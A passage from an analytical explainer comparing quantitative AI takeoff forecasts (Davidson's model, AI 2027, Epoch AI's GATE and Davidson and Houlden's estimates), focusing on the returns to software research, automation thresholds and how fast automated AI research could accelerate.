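The simulation continues past full automation. With the updated inputs, the effective compute of the largest models grows by about 10 orders of magnitude in 2028 and 2029, with most of that growth coming after AI can do all cognitive work. Davidson didn't design the model for this period, and he estimated separately what AI researchers might achieve on their own.

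Davidson's calculation in the *Takeoff speeds report* begins with about 20,000 skilled software researchers who take two years to double software efficiency, which is 40,000 years of work. He guessed that a doubling would take a hundred times more work, or 4 million years, by the time AI takes over the research, because people would already have made the easier discoveries. A developer that had spent four months training its AI with 10^32 effective FLOP could run 100 million AI researchers on a tenth of the computing power it used for training. They would do 4 million years of work in about two weeks. Davidson's own figure for the first doubling is about a month.

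Whether the following doublings come faster or slower depends on r. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that Davidson gave a 65% chance to a "software-only singularity", his earlier name for a software intelligence explosion. If it happened, his median estimate was a gain of 2 to 3 OOMs of effective compute. He also thought AI would probably design and help produce better chips at the same time, adding to the gains from software.

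### Why AI 2027 gives a shorter takeoff

Most of the difference between Davidson's three-year takeoff and AI 2027's one-year takeoff comes from where each forecast starts. Kokotajlo and Lifland start at the superhuman coder, which already makes software research five times faster. In Davidson's simulations, much of takeoff passes before software research speeds up that much.

Davidson's median results can be roughly aligned with *AI 2027*. Software efficiency doubles every 2.9 years ten years before full automation, every 1.2 years two years before, and every 0.2 years one year before. A fivefold speed-up from the 2.9-year rate would mean a doubling about every seven months, which the FTM reaches between one and two years before full automation. Part of that acceleration comes from hiring more people, so the match with the superhuman coder isn't exact. But it suggests that one to two of Davidson's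 three years have passed before the takeoff period in *AI 2027* begins.

*AI 2027* is also faster partly because it assumes a superhuman coder as early as March 2027, whereas Davidson's median takeoff time includes cases where AI is hard to build and takeoff is slow. If he had considered only cases with such an early start, his median would probably have been shorter, as it was when he lowered the training requirement.

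The remaining difference is between one to two years in the FTM and about four months in *AI 2027*, where the interval runs from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). These intervals also end at different points, because an SAR has to do only one profession's work, while full automation in the FTM requires AI to do every cognitive task in the economy, including the hardest. AI companies also have plenty of data on that one profession and a strong incentive to automate it. However, counting only research tasks would lengthen Davidson's takeoff, because AI can do a fifth of research tasks before it can do a fifth of all tasks, so the interval would start earlier.

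Kokotajlo and Lifland also measure research ability differently. In the FTM, better AI counts as more labour on a fixed list of tasks. In *AI 2027*, research taste separately affects the speed of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the example of an AI that chooses experiments brilliantly but can't run them any faster than people do. Even if researchers spend half their time running experiments, this AI could more than double the speed of research, because it would learn more from each experiment. This reasoning lets them raise the progress multiplier tenfold between the SAR and the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), even though there are no research tasks left to automate.

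Research taste probably matters in this way, and a share of tasks is a poor measure of it. But *AI 2027* bases the size of the effect on eight people's answers about their colleagues, and extrapolates from them far beyond the best human researcher. Davidson's task shares are also hard to observe, though he could fit the growth of software and hardware to past data.

The two forecasts also differ on r, the returns to research. *AI 2027* uses an r of about 4, twice Davidson's 2022 best guess for r at the time of full automation. He has since lowered that guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland think his method misses part of the progress because it only measures efficiency "down", meaning how much less compute 2025 algorithms need to match an AI from 2015. They would also measure "up", meaning how much more compute 2015 algorithms would need to match an AI from 2025.

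That second figure could be far larger, and for some abilities it might be infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the example of chess, where Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and still not play as well as the best computer. Davidson doubles his estimate of r to allow for new abilities, but they think this is too little. Their argument is a good reason to expect a higher value, but it doesn't show that the value is 4. They acknowledge that measuring upward is harder, and their own figure depends on a guess about human-only time.

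The choice of r affects the speed of takeoff less than it might seem, at least at first. Suppose the first doubling of software after full automation takes a month and r then stays constant. Three more orders of magnitude of progress would require about ten doublings.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 87% as long | 5.8 months |
| 2 | 71% as long | 3.3 months |
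| 4 | 59% as long | 2.5 months |

All three values of r give a thousandfold improvement within six months. But r falls as software approaches its limits, and a takeoff that starts with r = 4 can continue much longer than one that starts with r = 1.25 before r drops below 1.

The larger disagreement is therefore about how far AI improves on a fixed supply of chips. Davidson also expected superintelligence within a year of human-level AI, but not from software progress alone. By the rough conversion that Davidson and Houlden later used, getting from full automation of research to the SIAR takes about six OOMs of effective compute. Davidson's median software explosion would cover at most half of that, and he gave a 35% chance that no such explosion would happen. In *AI 2027*, software progress alone reaches the SIAR in eight months and continues to superintelligence.

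## Epoch AI's GATE model of growth and automation

Davidson had to assume how quickly companies and investors would increase their spending on AI. In GATE, an imaginary planner runs the world economy and chooses how much to spend, knowing how much each investment will eventually add to consumption. Epoch AI otherwise kept much of Davidson's framework, including the effective-compute gap between partial and full automation.

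GATE has three modules that form a loop. Investment buys effective compute, which lets AI take over tasks. AI labour then raises world output, which funds more investment. This loop runs through chip factories and the rest of the economy, unlike the software loop in *AI 2027*.

### From investment to effective compute

The planner can spend on chips, hardware research or software research. Hardware research improves only the chips that companies buy afterwards, while software research gets more out of every chip already installed. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, knows of no earlier model that made this distinction and considers it critical for understanding investment.

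In 2025, one dollar buys chips that can perform 10^18 FLOP a year. The price rises steeply if the whole world tries to expand at once, because a new chip factory takes about two years to build. If x is the compute added in a year as a share of the existing stock, the default settings in *GATE* give

cost = normal price × ((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / (8x)

Adding 10% to the stock costs 1.3 times the normal price, adding 50% costs 3.75 times, and adding 100% costs 10 times. About 30% of the stock wears out each year.

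Software follows the semi-endogenous rule, with money as the input:

growth of software efficiency = θ × I^λ / S^φ

Here I is annual spending on software research, which starts at about $5 billion, and S is software efficiency. The exponent φ sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ sets how much extra spending helps. The constant θ makes software efficiency grow by 70% a year at first. Growth in the model also slows as software efficiency approaches a fixed cap.

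This is slower than Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's estimate of threefold a year, because Epoch AI expects progress towards automating every task to lag behind progress on narrow benchmarks.

Epoch AI sets λ at 0.14, so ten times the spending makes software progress only 38% faster. The figure is low because it combines two effects. Researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, an effect Epoch AI estimates from the history of the chess program Stockfish. Some of the extra money also goes to higher prices, such as researchers' salaries, instead of more research.

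The returns to software research, r, equal λ divided by φ. The *GATE* paper sets φ at 0.32, which makes r about 0.44, but the online documentation lists an r of 1.25. The paper appears to have adjusted λ for rising prices without adjusting φ to match. The discrepancy is large enough to put the two values of r on opposite sides of 1.

### From effective compute to automated tasks

The planner divides effective compute between training AI and running it. The largest training run determines which tasks AI can do:

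share of tasks = 10% + 90% × log(C / C_start) / log(C_full / C_start)

In GATE, C is the effective compute of the largest training run, adjusted for how long the AI can reason when it works. AI can already do 10% of tasks in 2025. That share starts to rise when C reaches C_start, about 10^30.6 FLOP, and reaches 100% at C_full, or 10^36.5 FLOP. The thresholds are about six orders of magnitude apart, so each tenfold increase in C between them automates another 15% of tasks. In Davidson's best guess, the gap is four orders of magnitude.

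Longer reasoning can replace some of the training. At most, it has the same effect as making the training run about 300 times larger, so AI could do every task after a run of roughly 10^34 effective FLOP. But if a task requires ten times more training compute than the largest run has used, AI needs 100 times more compute to do the work.

Even without that penalty, some AI workers need far more compute than others. Epoch AI assumes that replacing one human worker takes 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest tasks, a figure loosely based on software that reads printed characters. For the hardest tasks it takes 10^24 FLOP a year, somewhat more than an estimate for the human brain. The world's AI compute at the start of 2025, about 10^28 FLOP a year, could run ten trillion AI workers on the easiest tasks but only ten thousand on the hardest.

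The 10^36.5 requirement comes from the Cotra report that Davidson also started from. The AI Futures Project objects that better evidence was available by 2025, and it estimates the requirement by extrapolating AI's performance on benchmarks. It relies mainly on the evaluation organisation METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete. The objection is a good reason to doubt GATE's dates, because Epoch AI lists the training requirement among the settings that matter most. But the AI Futures Project acknowledges that benchmark trends sometimes break, and it still has to guess what task length would correspond to an automated coder.

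### From automated tasks to world output

In its default form, GATE calculates world output from labour and capital:

output = A × labour^0.65 × capital^0.35

A is a constant. Labour combines the work done on every task:

labour = (average of (workers on each task)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

In GATE, the number of workers on a task includes both humans and AI if AI can do the task, and only humans otherwise. As in Davidson's model, ρ sets how much the tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest. GATE uses a value of −0.65.

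The size of this bottleneck also depends on whether people can change jobs. By default in GATE, anyone whose task AI takes over moves at once to a task that still needs humans. An optional setting prevents people from moving. The table gives the largest possible increase in output compared with no automation, if AI labour is unlimited on the tasks it can do and capital stays fixed.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Output if people can change tasks | Output if nobody can |
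|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 3.1 times | 2 times |
| 70% | 7.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 45 times | 10 times |

Even partial automation can therefore raise output considerably, and capital would grow too. Golub mainly criticizes the model for holding ρ constant. AI that does routine work might make experienced professionals more productive at first, then become good enough to supervise or replace them. He suggests that a changing ρ could alter many of the model's predictions, as could new tasks that appear as AI takes over old ones.

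Golub also objects to Epoch AI's description of AI as labour that the economy can accumulate. He argues that the economy accumulates chips and algorithms instead, since companies can start and stop individual AI workers whenever they like. The distinction doesn't change GATE's results, but it clarifies that the model's AI workforce can grow only as fast as its chips and software.

### One turn of the loop

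Each year, the planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital (such as buildings and machines), chips, hardware research and software research. It seeks the plan that gives people the most benefit from consumption over time, with future benefits discounted by 5% per year.

One turn of the loop might start with $200 billion spent on chips and $5 billion on software research, GATE's default starting values. The example below uses the model's equations but not its solver.

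1. At the normal price, $200 billion would buy 20 times the existing stock of compute. Because of the cost of rapid expansion, it buys only about 1.3 times the stock. After wear and tear, the world has about twice as much compute as before.
2. Software efficiency rises by 70%, so the chips now supply about 3.4 × 10^28 effective FLOP a year.
3. Suppose the planner uses half of this for training. After a year, the largest training run has grown from 5 × 10^25 to about 1.7 × 10^28 effective FLOP, and AI can do 13% of tasks instead of 10%.
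4. The other half runs AI workers. The new tasks still require a lot of reasoning, so there is only enough compute for about 20 million workers on them.
5. These workers add 0.6% to a human labour force of 3.6 billion. World output rises by about 0.4%, or $400 billion a year, which is already twice the original investment.

The next cycle starts with more chips, better software and a larger economy. The planner also knows that AI will eventually be able to do every task, so it has good reason to invest long before the returns arrive.

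The third step helps explain why automation starts so quickly in GATE. The largest training run grows more than 300-fold because the planner can put half the world's AI compute into it, whereas real companies divide their compute among competing models, customers and experiments. Epoch AI treats all training as one continuous run. This probably matters a lot in the first few years, because the largest run in GATE's starting values is only 0.5% of the AI compute available in a year. Epoch AI says the simplification makes little difference, because a few large runs already use most training compute.

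Greenblatt, who also reviewed the model, points out that it doesn't set aside any compute for AI research experiments. He thinks companies currently use more compute for research than for either training or useful work for customers.

The planner is also unrealistic because it counts everyone's gains from research, while a company would count only its own and so invest less. Epoch AI offers an optional setting that imitates this by lowering the returns to research. Golub would also like the model to include taxes and subsidies. He notes that companies ignore some of the harm AI could do, such as loss of control over weapons, so it isn't obvious that they invest too little.

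### What GATE forecasts

With GATE's default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, compared with about 3% in a normal year. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth passes 30%, a common threshold for "explosive growth", when AI can do roughly 50 to 70% of tasks.

Epoch AI's launch announcement for *GATE* reports that even with conservative settings, the world can build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. The announcement doesn't give a single date for full automation, but the AI Futures Project reports that under GATE's median settings, AI becomes able to do everything in 2034.

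These results suggest a takeoff of moderate length. Growth of 23% in 2027 implies that AI can do about 30% of tasks by then, which leaves around seven years until it can do all of them. Davidson's median was about three years, even though it started from a lower share. GATE is slower at least partly because its thresholds are further apart and AI doesn't directly speed up its own research.

Potlogea and Ho themselves consider 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They ran the model again with all three of its optional restrictions: workers could not switch tasks, research produced smaller gains, and investors saw a 50% chance that AI would never be able to do more than 30% of tasks. Growth still reached 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, and exceeded 30% around full automation. They concluded that bottlenecks slow growth less than they had expected.

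GATE's early forecasts were wrong. Its default planner invests about a quarter of world output in AI in 2025, but actual investment in 2025 and 2026 was a small fraction of that. By December 2026 the world economy also showed no sign of accelerating towards the 23% growth that depends on this investment.

This failure is mostly evidence against the planner, and Epoch AI warned that the planner's first investments could differ greatly from real ones. No real investor knows that AI will eventually do every task, or can redirect a quarter of the world economy in a year. The failure is weaker evidence about how much AI could do with a given amount of compute. A fairer test would put actual investment into the model and compare the predicted share of automated tasks with the real one, but nobody can measure that share directly.

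The exact figures also depend on whether the solver finds the best plan. GATE has over forty parameters, and Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* calls its method for finding a solution "clunky" and says that the optional settings can make it unstable. Epoch AI recommends the model for studying broad patterns and considers its numerical predictions much less reliable.

### Why GATE stops at human level

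GATE's list of tasks contains only work that humans already do. AI can do this work more cheaply and in larger quantities, but it can't do anything that people can't. Once AI can do every task on the list, a larger training run adds almost nothing, so the planner stops training.

Epoch AI doesn't believe this would really happen. It says in the documentation that training might remain useful for valuable work beyond human ability, and that the model probably makes poor predictions both near full automation and after it. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, most of the progress comes after AI matches the best human researchers. GATE has no equivalent of that scenario's superintelligent AI researcher or ASI.

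This is Greenblatt's most serious criticism. He calls some of GATE's assumptions "fatal" because they amount to ignoring AI that is faster or better than humans. He asks how AI improves as a researcher when it is trained with more compute, and whether it could build chip factories faster or do without them. He also says he is unsure how GATE handles diminishing returns near the limits of software. GATE does include this slowdown, but it leaves out the other things he asks about.

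GATE also keeps A constant in its output equation, so AI can't make the economy more productive through discoveries in medicine, energy or other fields. Erdil and colleagues explain in *GATE* that under many settings, including such discoveries would make growth accelerate without limit. The planner's future consumption would then be infinite, and the usual method for finding the best plan would no longer work. Without them, growth in GATE levels off after full automation. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that the omission may make their estimates of AI's economic effects too low.

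### Paying for research or letting AI do it

The largest structural difference between GATE and *AI 2027* is how software improves. In *AI 2027*, better AI does more and better research with the same chips. In GATE, better AI helps software research only by raising world output, which gives the planner more money to spend on it. Each dollar spent has the same effect whether AI is primitive or as capable as any human.

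With λ at 0.14, GATE's planner would have to spend about 100,000 times as much on software research to match the fivefold speed-up that *AI 2027* forecasts from a superhuman coder. That would cost around $500 trillion a year, more than four times world output, even before ideas get harder to find.

A software intelligence explosion is therefore practically impossible in GATE. Potlogea and Ho say that software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew absurdly fast, such as by more than 1,000% a year. In *AI 2027*, software can improve that quickly while the rest of the economy has barely changed.

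GATE's research equations contain only spending and the progress made so far. The AI Futures Project describes GATE as if AI gradually took over software and hardware research tasks, but that is how Davidson's model works. Greenblatt's reading was more accurate. He couldn't tell how GATE accounted for more capable AI speeding up research, and he suspected that no choice of settings would make up for the difference. GATE's most aggressive preset scenario, which uses 95th-percentile settings, still gave a much slower takeoff than his own median.

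Erdil and colleagues chose total spending as the input to avoid tracking human and AI researchers separately. They also argue that spending becomes a more relevant measure of research as AI replaces human researchers. Users who expect people to remain a bottleneck can lower λ.

That last argument would be stronger if λ could change during a simulation. λ is so low partly because extra money bids up the wages of scarce human researchers. Once AI can do their work, a company can add researchers by running more copies, and better software makes each copy cheaper. A dollar should then buy far more research than it does today. Users can raise λ to as much as 1, but the higher value would apply from the start. At λ = 1, five times the spending would make research five times faster even in 2025, when nearly all researchers are still human.

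GATE therefore isn't evidence against a software-driven takeoff, because its equations rule one out in advance. It is more informative about what happens if AI progress continues to depend on chips and money. Greenblatt thinks it does a better job than earlier takeoff models of showing how AI revenue pays for more chip factories. *AI 2027*'s takeoff forecast leaves that process out.

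## Whether software progress speeds up or slows down after automation

GATE leaves out the feedback loop in which better AI does more and better research on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden focus almost entirely on this loop and ask whether progress keeps accelerating after the initial jump from automation. The answer depends on r, the returns to software research.

### The rule for doubling times

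Davidson and Houlden start from a semi-endogenous equation:

rate of software improvement = a × R^λ × S^(1 − β)

S is the level of software, counted by how much research the AI can do. It doubles if a company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips. A gain in ability also counts as a doubling if it speeds up research by the same amount. The exponent β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. R is the research input, which combines AI labour, L, with the compute for experiments, C:

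R = (bL)^α × (cC)^(1 − α)

The exponent α sets how much labour matters compared with experiments. Since AI does all the research, labour grows in proportion to software:

L = dS

The letters a, b, c and d are constants that set the starting speed. Compute is constant too, so after substituting for L and dividing by S, only S still varies:

growth rate of software = constant × S^(λα − β)

When software doubles, its growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λα − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λα) times as long. Davidson and Houlden write this with p = λα and r = λα/β, which makes β equal to p/r:

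time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the last. How much less depends on p. With their median values, λ is 0.6, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, which makes p 0.3 and r 1.2. With p at 0.3, doubling the AI workforce overnight would make progress only 23% faster.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, had used a simpler rule, equivalent to setting p at 1. When r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last under their rule, compared with 87% when p is 0.3.

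Davidson and Houlden assume that software, in their units, has recently doubled every three months. Their median guess is that automation makes progress eight times faster, so the first doubling would take about 11 days. The table shows what happens next if r stays constant.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15% longer | 40 days | 7.6 months |
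| 1 | The same | 11 days | 3.8 months |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter | 8 days | 3.2 months |
| 2.4 | 11% shorter | 4 days | 2.3 months |

Even with r at 0.6, software improves a thousandfold (ten doublings) in under eight months, compared with 30 months at the old pace. Progress doesn't slow to the old pace until after 15 doublings, about a year and a half after automation.

With r at 2.4, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to only about 100 days, after which the equation makes software infinitely good, which nobody expects to happen. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the form of the equation makes this result look easier to reach than it is. Growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity, for example if the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of capability. To reach infinity by a fixed date, the time AI takes to complete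 each trip around the feedback loop would have to shrink towards zero. Ord expects the acceleration to end once developers can't shorten that time any further.

Davidson and Houlden stop the runaway growth by lowering r by a fixed amount with each doubling, so that it reaches zero at a software ceiling. With their median inputs, r falls below 1 about a sixth of the way to the ceiling, and progress slows from then on. They also tried a version in which developers have to use some of their software gains to shorten training runs, which changed the results by at most two percentage points. But that version lets training times keep halving as long as progress accelerates, so it doesn't test the lower limit that Ord describes.

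### Estimates from human research

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software improves with how fast human research effort grows. The simplest method divides the first rate by the second. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, instead fit the equation with statistical models that allow for random fluctuations and sudden jumps. Most published estimates of r for software come from their work.

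| Field | Estimate of r | What the estimate measures | Main weakness as a guide to AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (90% interval 0.8 to 2.4) | Compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed score, 2012 to 2022 | Measures the cost of training AI, not of running it |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Data needed to learn a task | Measures data, not compute |
| Chess | 0.8 | Computing needed by the program Stockfish for a given playing strength | The program mostly didn't use deep learning |
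| Linear programming | 1.1 | Efficiency of programs that find the best plan under simple constraints | No deep learning |
| Boolean satisfiability | 3.5 | Efficiency of programs that look for values that make a logical formula true | No deep learning |

The computer-vision figure is the most relevant. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by counting the people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. This count misses changes in the quality of researchers. It also misses the growing supply of compute for experiments, which may have caused some of the progress.

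Davidson's 2023 estimate for the same field was about 2.5 before he halved it, which shows how much such choices matter. In the newer data, efficiency doubled every nine months, a continuously compounded growth rate of about 92% a year. An r of 1.4 then implies that research effort grew by about 66% a year, more than three times the 20% that Davidson used.

Erdil and colleagues explain why such gaps are common. A narrow measure of effort, such as the number of people working on leading chess programs, can grow much faster than a broad one, such as the number working on any game-playing program, because it starts from a lower base. They would prefer to use the measure that best fits the data, but often they can't tell from the data which measure is right, because none makes the equation fit significantly better than assuming that research effort has no effect. Their intervals don't include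 the uncertainty from choosing a measure.

Eth and Davidson also roughly estimate that r is about 4 for algorithms in general, since the typical algorithm for large problems improved by 28% a year over several decades while American employment and degrees in computing grew by about 7% a year. They warn that this estimate is especially uncertain. They also mention a preliminary Epoch AI analysis in which r is at least as high for language models as for computer vision.

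### From 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4 and make five adjustments to get from human research on image recognition to automated research on fixed hardware.

They first double it to 2.8, because developers can use more efficient training to make AI smarter instead of cheaper. The factor of two is their estimate of how many doublings of the workforce would be as useful as one doubling of effective training compute. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5.

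Davidson and Houlden then increase r to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and software that lets a model use tools. The computer-vision data include none of these. Eth and Davidson thought such improvements might as much as double r, but Davidson and Houlden multiply it by only 1.45 because developers may soon run out of ways to improve a fixed model.

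The next adjustment lowers r from 4 to 3 because experiment compute grew every year for human researchers but doesn't grow for the automated researchers in the simulation. If experiment compute had grown as fast as the workforce and mattered as much, as an α of 0.5 implies, it would account for half the measured progress, and r would fall to 2. Davidson and Houlden make a smaller cut because they think the most useful experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so researchers can't do more of these experiments than before.

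Growing hardware also helped researchers by letting them look for algorithms that work only at larger scales, where nobody had looked before. To remove this effect, Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 9/16, the ratio of Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time to OpenAI's estimate of 16 months, which tracks a fixed level of performance. This lowers r to 1.7.

Finally, they expect researchers to have found many of the easier improvements by the time AI takes over research. If software is ten OOMs from its ceiling and r falls steadily to zero over that distance, each OOM of progress lowers r by 0.17. They expect three OOMs of progress by 2030, which leaves r at 1.2. If AI took over research in 2027, as in *AI 2027*, r would be about 1.4 by the same rule.

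The final figure is so close to 1 that a different choice at any of these steps could change whether progress accelerates. For example, if r fell to 2 instead of 3 when experiment compute stopped growing, the remaining steps would bring it to about 0.8. Davidson and Houlden therefore give r a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance of being above 1. That is close to the 50% chance that Davidson and colleagues gave for accelerating software progress a few months earlier.

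### What the simulation predicts

The simulation draws each input at random from a range.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r when AI takes over research | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the software ceiling, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Every distance in the range is equally likely. For the other inputs, each doubling within the range is equally likely, so a speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32.

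The table shows how much the results depend on acceleration by comparing them with a simple calculation that uses the same initial speed-ups but keeps r at exactly 1 and has no ceiling. In that calculation, progress jumps when AI takes over the research and then continues at the new pace.

| Result | Probability in the simulation | Probability with a constant pace |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress within 1 year | 57% | 60% |
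| At least 3 years of progress within 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years of progress within 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 10 years of progress within 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The one-year results are almost the same in both columns. An eightfold speed-up gives eight years of software progress in a year, or four years of overall progress. So three years of progress in one year doesn't require any acceleration after the initial jump, but ten years of progress in four months does, because even the highest initial speed-up is too small to produce it.

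By Davidson and Houlden's rough conversion, the third row is close to *AI 2027*'s median takeoff, which is why they give about a 20% chance to a faster one. In *AI 2027*, however, the superhuman coder speeds up research by less than Davidson and Houlden's median. Most of the progress comes later, as the multiplier rises, so a forecast like this depends much more on r.

Davidson and Houlden also simulated AI taking over research gradually over five years, which raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 17% to 32%. This version simulates the progress before full automation instead of subtracting it in advance, so they used a median r of 1.7 and a more distant ceiling. They think these two changes explain the increase. They still describe this pace as somewhat unlikely, but the result suggests that the main simulation may give too little weight to very fast takeoffs.

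### Cheaper AI or more capable AI

Kokotajlo and Lifland put r at about 4 and object that Davidson's method, which measures efficiency "down", undercounts new capabilities.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's value of 4 is comparable to Davidson and Houlden's 1.2, despite the difference in method. In Davidson and Houlden's equation, a fixed human staff raises S^β in proportion to the time it works. Once AI takes over, its speed relative to those humans grows as S^p. Each doubling of total human-only research time therefore doubles the progress multiplier p/β times, and p/β is r. Kokotajlo and Lifland define r in the same way, so the difference between 1.2 and 4 reflects a disagreement about returns, not just about units.

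Davidson and Houlden's answer is the first doubling in their list, from 1.4 to 2.8, which treats a smarter AI as a larger number of ordinary ones. The equation assumes that each further step up in ability speeds up research by the same proportion as the last, and S grows by as many imaginary workers as that speed-up requires. This still allows for a brilliant researcher who can do something no real crowd could.

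Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that a factor of 2 is too small for qualitatively new abilities. To reach an r of 4 with automation in 2027 while keeping the other four adjustments, they would need a factor between 5 and 6. Doubling the effective compute used to train an AI would then have to help research as much as having about 50 times as many copies of it. The experiments and productivity studies suggest it helps only as much as having three to six times as many copies. This evidence comes from small models and human workers, so it can't rule out a larger effect above human level, but it doesn't support one either.

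Kokotajlo and Lifland's chess example is also weaker evidence than it seems. Magnus Carlsen could never match the best program because he can't enlarge his brain, but an old chess program can use more compute. As Eth and Davidson note, Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, played better with more compute because it could look further ahead. The extra compute it would need to match a modern program may be enormous but is finite.

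Davidson and Houlden's forecast also depends on this allowance. When they count only how efficiently AI runs and leave out gains in ability, they estimate r at 1 to 2 and still think it is fairly likely to be above 1. But they don't apply the three deductions that lowered their main estimate from 4 to 1.2. The same deductions would lower this range to between 0.3 and 0.6, and progress would slow down.

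Newer research on algorithms supports Kokotajlo and Lifland's objection but also suggests that progress will be harder on fixed hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Gundlach and colleagues (2025) that algorithms for the main training run improved efficiency by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scales, but only 1.5 times at small scales. Measurements at an old, small scale therefore understate how much new algorithms improve the best AI. But part of the past progress then came from moving to larger scales, which a company with fixed hardware can't do. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which new algorithms stop helping once they need more training compute than the company has, and AI stagnates until it gets more chips.

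Davidson and Houlden's factor of 9/16 already allows for some of this. If progress on fixed hardware looked more like the small-scale trend, the factor would be about 0.44, and r would be about 0.9 instead of 1.2. One comparison between scales isn't enough to determine the value, but it makes an r as high as 4 on fixed hardware harder to defend.

### Estimates from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to sustain itself while humans still do part of the research. They multiply three numbers:

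1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, including experiment compute. Both efficiency and effort have roughly tripled each year, which makes the return about 1.
2. The response of research to capability is how much more research a company gets done when its AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of AI ability.
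3. The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5, which means that a 1% gain in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points.

Progress keeps accelerating on its own if the product is above 1, so one more point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would by itself have to raise a company's research productivity by 15%.

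Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, below the threshold. The true gain is probably smaller, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, so the loop could pass the threshold soon.

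Their conclusion depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress they use. The threefold figure dates from 2024 and covers only the main training run. They also cite two newer estimates, 3.5 and 10 times a year, that include later improvements. If efficiency improves tenfold a year and research effort still only triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9% they calculate. But research effort may also have grown faster, which would lower the return again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months.

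This calculation shows that the growth of research inputs is as uncertain now as it was in the computer-vision data, even though AI companies could measure it much more easily. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research. The calculation doesn't measure r after full automation, when research no longer has to wait for humans.

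Feedback loops outside software can also speed up progress. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, extends the semi-endogenous equation to several technologies that improve one another and to an economy that pays for them. A matrix records how strongly each input speeds up the growth of every other input. Growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a single number for the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1. Several loops can therefore accelerate growth together even if each is too weak to do so alone. Davidson and colleagues used a simpler version of this reasoning in 2025, when they added up the r values of separate loops. They estimated a 50% chance of acceleration from software alone, 75% with better chip designs, and 90% with automated chip production as well.

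Ord points out that the 2026 paper models AI that becomes cheaper to run, not more intelligent. He calls the result a "labour explosion" and considers it roughly a lower limit, because AI could also work on making itself smarter. Davidson and Houlden try to include this through their allowance for ability.

Even if r is above 1, AI might not improve faster at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broader ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI might improve more and more rapidly at work that a computer can check quickly, such as making code run faster, but slowly at work that depends on scarce data or human judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect many research skills to transfer to other fields. If the skills transfer less than they expect, AI research could accelerate as fast as it does in *AI 2027* and still take much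 longer to produce ASI.

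## How far a fixed supply of experiment compute limits automated research

In Davidson and Houlden's equation for research input, enough AI labour can make up for any shortage of compute, so research on a fixed stock of chips has no maximum speed. Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion doubt this because machine learning is largely experimental. Researchers often need chips to train a model before they can tell whether an idea works.

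Kokotajlo and Lifland project that the leading company in *AI 2027* will own the equivalent of 10 million H100s, Nvidia chips used to train AI. With 5% of that compute, it could run the equivalent of 50,000 AI researchers, each working 30 times as fast as the best humans. That is about 900 times the labour of its human staff. Because the stock of chips stays the same, each hour of research has about a 900th of the chip time it had before.

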